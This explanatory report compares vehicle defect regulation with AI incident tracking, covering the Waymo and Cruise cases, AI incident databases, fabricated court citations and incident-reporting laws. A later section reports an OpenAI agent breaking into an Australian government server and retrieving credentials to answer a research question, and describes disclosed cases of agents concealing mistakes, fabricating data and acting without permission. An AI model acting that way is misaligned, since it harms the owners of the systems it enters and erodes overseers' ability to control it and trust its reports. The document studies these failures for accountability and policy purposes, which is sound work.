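Less than five months later, on 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere after two incidents led California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). It then recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis after 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes, but had no final repair ready (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). A second recall on the same day covered cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not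 stay stopped (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The restriction protects people before anyone has found a repair, much as CISA makes agencies disconnect machines they can't update. After its cars drove into standing water, Waymo also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while NHTSA (2026) listed the permanent remedy as still under development. Waymo can do this because it owns and operates the whole fleet. Tesla's customers own their cars, so switching off Autopilot would take away a feature they had paid for.

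### Cruise leaves out the dragging

The penalties for an incomplete report became clear after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

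Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of both its first report to NHTSA and the 10-day update. Readers of either report would have concluded that another driver had caused an accident the Cruise car could hardly have avoided. The dragging was the part Cruise could prevent from happening again, by changing what its cars did after a collision.

Cruise said it had tried to show regulators the full video. Lawyers it hired found that a poor internet connection had disrupted playback in some meetings, and that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

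On 24 October California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
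| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 for submitting a false report |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had invested in Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the reporting failure was probably not the only cause.

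California, not NHTSA, had the power to suspend the permits. In a state without a permit system, Cruise would have faced mainly the fines and the recall.

### Gaps in the crash data

A company has to report only the crashes it hears about, and how many it hears about depends on its technology. In the first data NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other carmakers relied more on customers to tell them. A carmaker whose vehicles send no data could therefore report fewer crashes even if its system were less safe.

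Even Tesla misses many crashes. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company received data mainly when a crash set off an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner, and that airbags open in only 18% of crashes reported to police. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can also prevent a car from sending data. The order doesn't require carmakers to collect better data. NHTSA says companies have also confused the two types of system in their reports, and it is working with them on corrections.

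Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report from the public as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla withheld its accounts of the first crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin. NHTSA can still read the full reports, but outside researchers can't tell whether two crashes had the same cause or whether a new software version fixed a problem.

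The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven with the system on, so no one can calculate a crash rate from NHTSA's public crash data alone.

The manufacturer chooses the remedy. Waymo finished installing its school bus update 23 days before it filed the recall, and Tesla let drivers reverse part of its Autopilot update. Neither company had to pass an independent test before releasing its update. NHTSA can demand test results and open an inquiry, as it did in both cases, but by then the cars are already driving with the new software.

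### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Both companies answer criticism by comparing their cars with human drivers. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against a US average of about one for every 702,000 miles. The rates differ ninefold, but people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla also counts mainly crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure appears to include milder ones. If airbags open in 18% of crashes, counting only those crashes would make an average driver look more than five times safer.

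Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported about the same reduction, 92%. The comparison is stronger than Tesla's because it uses human crash rates from the cities where Waymo operates, and because Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can check the calculation against the crash reports.

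Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations for this in the autumn of 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, while the district recorded about 20 violations by Waymo. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals don't establish which are more careful. But in the January case that the NTSB described, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

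A low overall crash rate is a good reason to keep the cars on the road while Waymo works on the problem. The problem still needs fixing, because a fault in shared software can recur in thousands of cars and one update can remove it from all of them. In December 2025, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

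## Public AI incident databases: records without repairs

Waymo has to report certain crashes to a regulator that can order it to recall its driving software. Most AI companies face no comparable oversight when a chatbot invents a court case or gives a teenager dangerous advice. A few new laws require reports of the most serious AI incidents, but the public record of AI failures still consists mainly of databases that editors and software compile from news stories. The people who run these databases can't require a developer to respond to them or repair a product.

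### How the databases find incidents

The best-known public AI incident databases are the AI Incident Database, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

| Database | Source of material | Who decides what to include | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors, who mostly send news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents |
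| AIAAIC repository | Public submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | At least 1,478 entries |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | A news platform that groups articles about the same event | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The first and last sizes come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026). The AIAAIC figure is the number of entries that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected from the repository for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* The repository may hold more, since they also mention a classification scheme based on over 2,000 AIAAIC incidents.

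The engineer Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies were repeating mistakes that others had already made. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) names aviation and nuclear power as models. The database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues). Its coverage depends on a fairly small group, as 123 named contributors have supplied 84% of all submissions. The AIAAIC repository emphasizes accountability and effects on society, and has fields for the harm, its consequences and any response.

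The OECD's monitor is much larger partly because it uses software instead of editors. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it may count an article that appears a week later as a second incident. It also includes general stories about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained.

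None of the databases reliably groups incidents by failure mode. The AI Incident Database labels an event a "variant" if it has the same cause, similar harm and the same system as a known incident. But its editors still match each new report to an incident by hand, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) points out that this delays the discovery of patterns. The paper presents a tool that ranks the most likely matches. The tool should help an editor see that two articles describe the same accident, but not that 50 accidents have the same cause. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, the database had more than 750 incidents, and researchers had classified the technical causes of 188.

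### What news reports leave out

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with an eating disorder to diet, and an engineer at another company wants to prevent its chatbot from doing the same. The engineer needs to know which model was running, what instructions the operator had given it, and what the user had typed earlier in the conversation. A news article will probably have only a screenshot and a statement from a spokesperson.

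Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cars. The database has several entries for crashes of the same model, and the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one fault from another. Requiring companies to report would help, but some details would still be missing, because the companies' logs may not record enough and customers can modify a system without the developer knowing.

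The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, but most near misses never become news. Coverage of actual harm is uneven too. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to capture sudden, dramatic failures that hurt articulate English speakers. The databases are likely to miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

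News reports also rarely include exposure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it for the chatbot conversations about self-harm:

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
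| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations that were harmful nearly halved. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous to talk to.

The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and OpenAI measured bad responses on especially difficult conversations, so the totals may be much too high. Allowing for some of this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use rose while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. The trend was too unclear to classify in 32% of their simulations.

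### Few replies from the companies responsible

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging reports that contained an official response from the system's developer or the organisation using it. They hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong and how they would prevent a repeat. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that by March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 of the database's 4,743 reports (3.4%), covering 48 of its 962 incidents.

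Only 5 of these 163 were official responses from the company responsible, which is what the editors wanted. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a report by a security robot's operator after the robot collided with a 16-month-old boy. These companies promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learned or would change. No company appeared to have submitted its response to the database itself.

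In other tagged reports, a spokesperson answered a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said customers could tailor it to their own practice. Many reports recorded the reactions of people who had no control over the product. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, the 21 tagged reports covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and legislators.

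Knowing who made the system did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which the developer and deployer were both unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. These shares imply a response rate of roughly 4% for the first group and 15% for the second.

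The figures suggest that being publicly identified puts little pressure on a developer to explain itself. They don't show that anonymous developers are more responsive, since the responses to deepfakes came from victims and politicians. Deepfakes are also fairly recent, so the editors may have tagged more of them. A company may also have repaired its product without announcing it.

Legal pressure seems to work better, although the evidence comes from only a handful of cases. Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company's own AI had harmed its users. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data protection law. Most of the other responses were insubstantial, though one company temporarily disabled some features. Detroit's police changed how they use facial recognition after three false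 arrests and a successful lawsuit.

### Announced actions are not verified repairs

Popchanovska and colleagues looked for any reported action after an incident, whoever took it. They gathered 9,705 entries from the three databases and used one news article for each, normally the first one linked. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the actions that each article described as following the incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. The model then gave 6,893 of the remaining entries up to five labels each from a list of 32 types of action.

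| Action reported | Share of classified entries, lowest and highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit, police action or regulatory action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or another financial or commercial measure | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The model's labels are fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. It still made some errors. For an entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, it wrongly recorded a restriction because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

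A larger problem is that the study counts announced actions without checking whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked. For example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, and the airline said it would update the chatbot. The study records that promise but doesn't show whether later customers got the right answer.

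The shares are also a poor guide to what companies do in private. Lawsuits make news and retraining a model usually doesn't, so the shares probably overstate legal action and understate technical repair. They probably undercount denial too, because a company that says nothing rarely gives a journalist a story. The first article about an incident may also appear before the company has had time to fix anything.

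### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, and both lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them in court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings from around the world about such filings.

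| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the later ones from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the legal AI company Vaquill. The total grew almost fifteenfold in 16 months, but the pace of additions levelled off in 2026.

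That could mean that the models have improved, that judges have stopped writing about every fake citation, or that Charlotin has less time to add cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them. Other trackers use different rules. Lee's British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026 and, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

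eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise in 2025, because in that case people should also have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. This isn't a strong argument, since courts have little reason to recheck the citations in cases they have already closed.

The database also doesn't show how many filings people write with AI. Use is clearly growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases per AI-assisted filing could therefore be falling even as the total rises.

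Courts have mainly responded by punishing the people who file the documents. In California, two law firms had to pay $31,000 to the other side. A lawyer in Utah had to refund the client, pay the opposing party's legal fees and donate $1,000 to a legal charity. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. Courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist.

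Penalties give lawyers a good reason to check their citations. They are less likely to deter people representing themselves, who account for most of the cases, according to Hicks. Many of these people will go to court only once and may never have heard of the earlier penalties.

None of this requires the developer to change the model. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five database entries about invented citations and found no reported restriction on the AI tools in any of them. Some companies have improved their products anyway. Legal publishers sell research tools that search a collection of real documents before answering. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which such tools still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. In another study, which Popchanovska and colleagues cite, general-purpose models produced false information for 58% to 88% of questions about US federal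 cases. The studies used different questions and tested models that are now old, so comparing them shows only roughly how much searching helps. But if searching real cases lowers the error rate, it is a partial fix.

Software can also catch fake citations before anyone files them. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers free tools that check citations against court records, and Charlotin also offers a checker. A court could use similar software to measure the rate of fake citations directly, by looking up every case cited in a random sample of 10,000 new filings every few months. This would find fakes that no judge had noticed, and a fall in that rate would be much better evidence of improvement than any change in the number of published decisions.

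### Why companies and governments hold back

The databases have influenced standards, research and public awareness. According to McGregor, the AI Incident Database helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, which led the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin work on incident standards. The Guardian used the database's analysis for a report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Richards and colleagues cite a study in which using the database in an undergraduate machine learning course improved students' understanding of AI harms and made the problem seem more urgent to them. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases to set a lower bound on the harm that has occurred.

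But McGregor considers these achievements "far from enough". He had hoped companies and governments would collect and share their own incident records, but eight years later few do.

McGregor blames the fear of lawsuits. Suppose an engineer writes a memo explaining that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations and that this contributed to a user's death. Colleagues need the memo to repair the chatbot, but the family's lawyer could obtain it and use it in court. The company may therefore prefer that nobody write it. McGregor says the risk is growing, and points to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies keep bug reports and user complaints, which can serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

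The risk of lawsuits convincingly explains why voluntary sharing has failed. It is a weaker argument against compulsory reporting, because carmakers and medical device manufacturers also face lawsuits and still send regulators large numbers of reports. Lawsuits are also one of the few things that have made organisations act on AI failures, as in Detroit, so protecting companies from lawsuits could remove a reason to fix those failures.

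According to McGregor, governments hesitate to create a public database of harms because it would help people sue powerful companies, which is politically difficult. Security data is less contentious because companies and the public both benefit when someone discloses a software flaw.

McGregor therefore has separate advice for each. A company should collect incidents internally and have its own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't add to its legal risk. In the chatbot example, the lawyers might require that safeguards work as well in the 500th message as in the first, without describing the death to the engineers. This could lead to repairs sooner than waiting for a law would. But outsiders couldn't check, and involving lawyers doesn't guarantee repairs, since some of GM's lawyers knew about the ignition switch long before the recall.

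McGregor argues that governments should start by collecting AI security incidents, clearly labeled as such, and expand to other harms once they have the staff and experience. They could build on the CVE catalogue and established practices for disclosing software flaws. Hidden instructions that cause an AI assistant to forward private email, for example, would fit such a system well.

A reporting system that starts with security would not cover invented citations, since nobody is attacking the chatbot, or most conversations about self-harm. Both would have to wait for the later expansion, which may be harder than it sounds. McGregor and a co-author, Kathrin Grosse, have themselves written for the OECD that security and general safety need different methods of incident reporting, so a government that starts with security might have to redesign much of the system.

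## AI incident laws: what must happen after the report

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents to an authority. Carmakers in the United States must both report and repair defects, but the three state AI laws require only reporting. The EU's AI Act also lets authorities order repairs, though its most detailed repair rules don't apply yet.

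### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. It has another for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets more exact deadlines than the Act.

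| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reportable event | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | Same definition; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Same definition as California |
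| Near misses | No | No, but the Code asks for data on related near misses | Only the deception | Only the deception |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
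| Duty to investigate | Yes | The Code asks for the root cause | None specific to an incident | None specific to an incident |
| Duty to correct | Yes | General duty to reduce systemic risks | None, beyond following the company's own safety framework | None, beyond following the company's own safety framework |
| Power to order a fix | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | Yes, including withdrawal and recall | No | No |
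| Publication | Not automatic | Not automatic | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by the office |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to correct; member states set penalties for late reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have annual independent audits, which no other state does. An auditor could check whether a company did what it promised after an incident, though perhaps not until a year later.

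### Where Europe can order a repair

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. Until then, the reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act covers very little.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. It puts a man who is having a stroke near the bottom of the queue, and he dies. Once the rules apply, events should go like this:

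1. The company reports the death to the national authority as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the software contributed, and no more than 10 days after it or the ambulance service becomes aware of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first.
2. It investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. Before telling the authority, it must not alter the software in a way that could obscure the cause.
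3. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include removing the product from the market.
4. If the authority finds that the software endangers people and breaks the Act's requirements, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

This covers more of the steps from report to repair than anything in the state laws, and on paper it is much faster than NHTSA's investigations. But the first step may fail, as with the brain scan software, because the company may conclude that this death was one of the expected errors. If the authority learns of the problem, it can act against a system that is dangerous even though it complies with the Act. Article 73 also doesn't set a closure test, so a company could satisfy an order by changing the software without showing that it now ranks strokes correctly.

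For general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Under the Code, developers should send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But it needs evidence of a serious risk across the EU before it can demand that a developer reduce that risk, so one bad incident may not be enough.

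### Reports without repairs in the American states

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" mainly by its consequences. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control of a model, but in both cases only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which in California means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

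The only near miss that either state requires companies to report is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's earlier version was broader in that it would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition, so companies don't have to apply two different tests to the same event, but they also have to report fewer kinds of events to New York.

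After a report arrives, California's Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it to other parts of government, but the office can't order the company to change the model. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework. The framework might therefore lead to a repair indirectly. For example, if a company has promised to suspend a model after a particular kind of incident and doesn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company writes the framework, so it can avoid that risk by promising less.

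The public hasn't yet learned anything from California's reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Leaving out names may encourage companies to be frank, but it will make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company fixed anything.

### An agent breaks into a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was an experimental model for internal use and did not have all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The task was supposed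 to train the model to find and interpret public statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

- 19 June: The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found that it could make Services Australia's statistics server carry out instructions without an account or password.
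- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. It had been reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after an earlier incident, in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face.
- 10 September, 2:42am: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for members of the public to report security problems.
- 11 September, 2:12pm: Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
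- 15 September: Services Australia confirmed that the server had a vulnerability.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach, nine days after the email.

OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. The government lost another nine days after that, partly because of its own procedures. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that these were designed for malicious attacks, not novel incidents like this one. The review also judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate".

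The first account was incomplete as well as late. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of September, the company's statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the email might have decided not to change any passwords.

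OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It disclosed activity at four Australian bodies:

| Body | What OpenAI's agents did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
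| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime map and received configuration details, job logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls and failed; downloaded data that appears to have been public |

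The Services Australia case involved two faults, which different organisations had to fix. The server accepted instructions from strangers, which Services Australia could fix as soon as it knew. While OpenAI delayed telling it, criminals could have exploited the same fault. The other fault was that the agent, when it couldn't find a statistic, broke into a server to look for it. Only OpenAI could fix that, and it could have started in August without telling anyone.

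### Would any of these laws have required a report?

Suppose an agent had done the same thing to a health statistics server in France, California or New York, and the developer had discovered it on 12 August. The New York column is written as if the RAISE Act had already been in force.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable? | No | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
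| Deadline if it were | 27 August | 17 August under the Code | 27 August | 15 August |
| Repair the authority could compel | None, because the system is not high-risk | Safeguards or restrictions, if the Commission found a serious risk | None | None |

In California and New York, the breach would not count as an incident because nobody died or was injured. California's law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a danger, but only at the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent deceived the company to evade its monitoring. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A company might mention a breach like this in a summary, but it wouldn't have to treat it as an incident.

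The European answer depends on whether the incident was serious and whether the Act applies, and both are disputed. Reading configuration files and aggregate statistics probably doesn't amount to serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, although copying patients' records might have. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the developer could argue that this one wasn't serious. The developer could also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes giving an agent access to live government websites. Even if the Commission won both arguments, its power to withdraw a model would have little effect on one that the company never intended to sell.

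A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because all these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, or later. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, Services Australia's server would still have been open for 57 days before anyone had to report the breach, because OpenAI took so long to find it in its own records. The report would also have gone to a state office, not to the server's owner. None of the reporting duties in the table requires the developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, even though that organisation most urgently needs to know.

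### Australia plans penalties for silence

Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered what should be reportable, to whom and with what penalties. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a model doing something its developer did not intend). The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but they don't create a duty to report or set a date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

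The Australian government has announced plans that go beyond the recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't report cyber incidents rapidly, refuse independent checks of their models or breach mandatory safety obligations. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

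The review also suggested a new criminal offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would give companies a reason to fix known faults, since ignoring an earlier incident would look unreasonable in court. It could also make them reluctant to document incidents, as McGregor says the fear of lawsuits already does. A duty to report would limit that problem, but only for incidents the company can't plausibly claim to have missed.

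The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. Both descriptions seem fair. An agent that breaks into a statistics server to answer a question about skin medicines might break into a hospital's systems to answer a different one. In aviation this would be a near miss, and most existing AI laws don't require anyone to report near misses.

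### What OpenAI has published about its agents

OpenAI now publishes some of these cases voluntarily. On 16 September 2026 it released six reports, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for reporting safety issues inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases.

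The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It also applies during development, so it covers the kind of event that the state laws miss. All six September cases happened in training or evaluation. They included agents that tried to conceal mistakes, made up data or acted without permission.

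These reports are more useful to engineers than the news stories in the public databases, because OpenAI has the full record of what its agents did. They also cover near misses during development, when a repair should be easier. A company that voluntarily publishes embarrassing cases deserves some credit.

OpenAI, however, chooses which cases to publish and can stop publishing at any time. Its disclosures can also be late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four cases it published in October "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. No one can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases either, because the number OpenAI found in its search of billions of runs depends on how hard it looked and what it decided to count.

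The fixes OpenAI describes are mostly containment. After the Australian breaches, it tightened network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and added controls to block live internet access. These are sensible first steps, much like Waymo keeping its cars off the freeway, because an agent can't break into a government server it can't reach. But customers will want agents that can use the internet, and blocking access doesn't make an agent less likely to break in when it has access.

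OpenAI could test for that directly by building a copy of the portal with the same security hole, giving agents 10,000 questions whose answers are hard to find, and counting how often they break in. If the old model broke in on 1 of every 500 questions, it would do so about 20 times. If the retrained model never broke in, that would be good evidence of a fix, unless it had recognized that the portal was fake. The state laws give no authority the power to require such a test.

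### How much should companies have to report?

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and the proposals for one differ in how much it should cover. Under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, the government should promote incident response, but companies would not have to report anything. A 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have added AI flaws to the national vulnerability database and required a study of voluntary reporting, but it lapsed without becoming law.

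In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues for a broad national database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could also voluntarily report near misses and operational failures. Jeanmarie thinks collecting incidents from many companies would help them find shared causes that none could see alone.

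Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants reporting limited to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He thinks a sweeping requirement would burden developers and might not produce useful information. He also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits.

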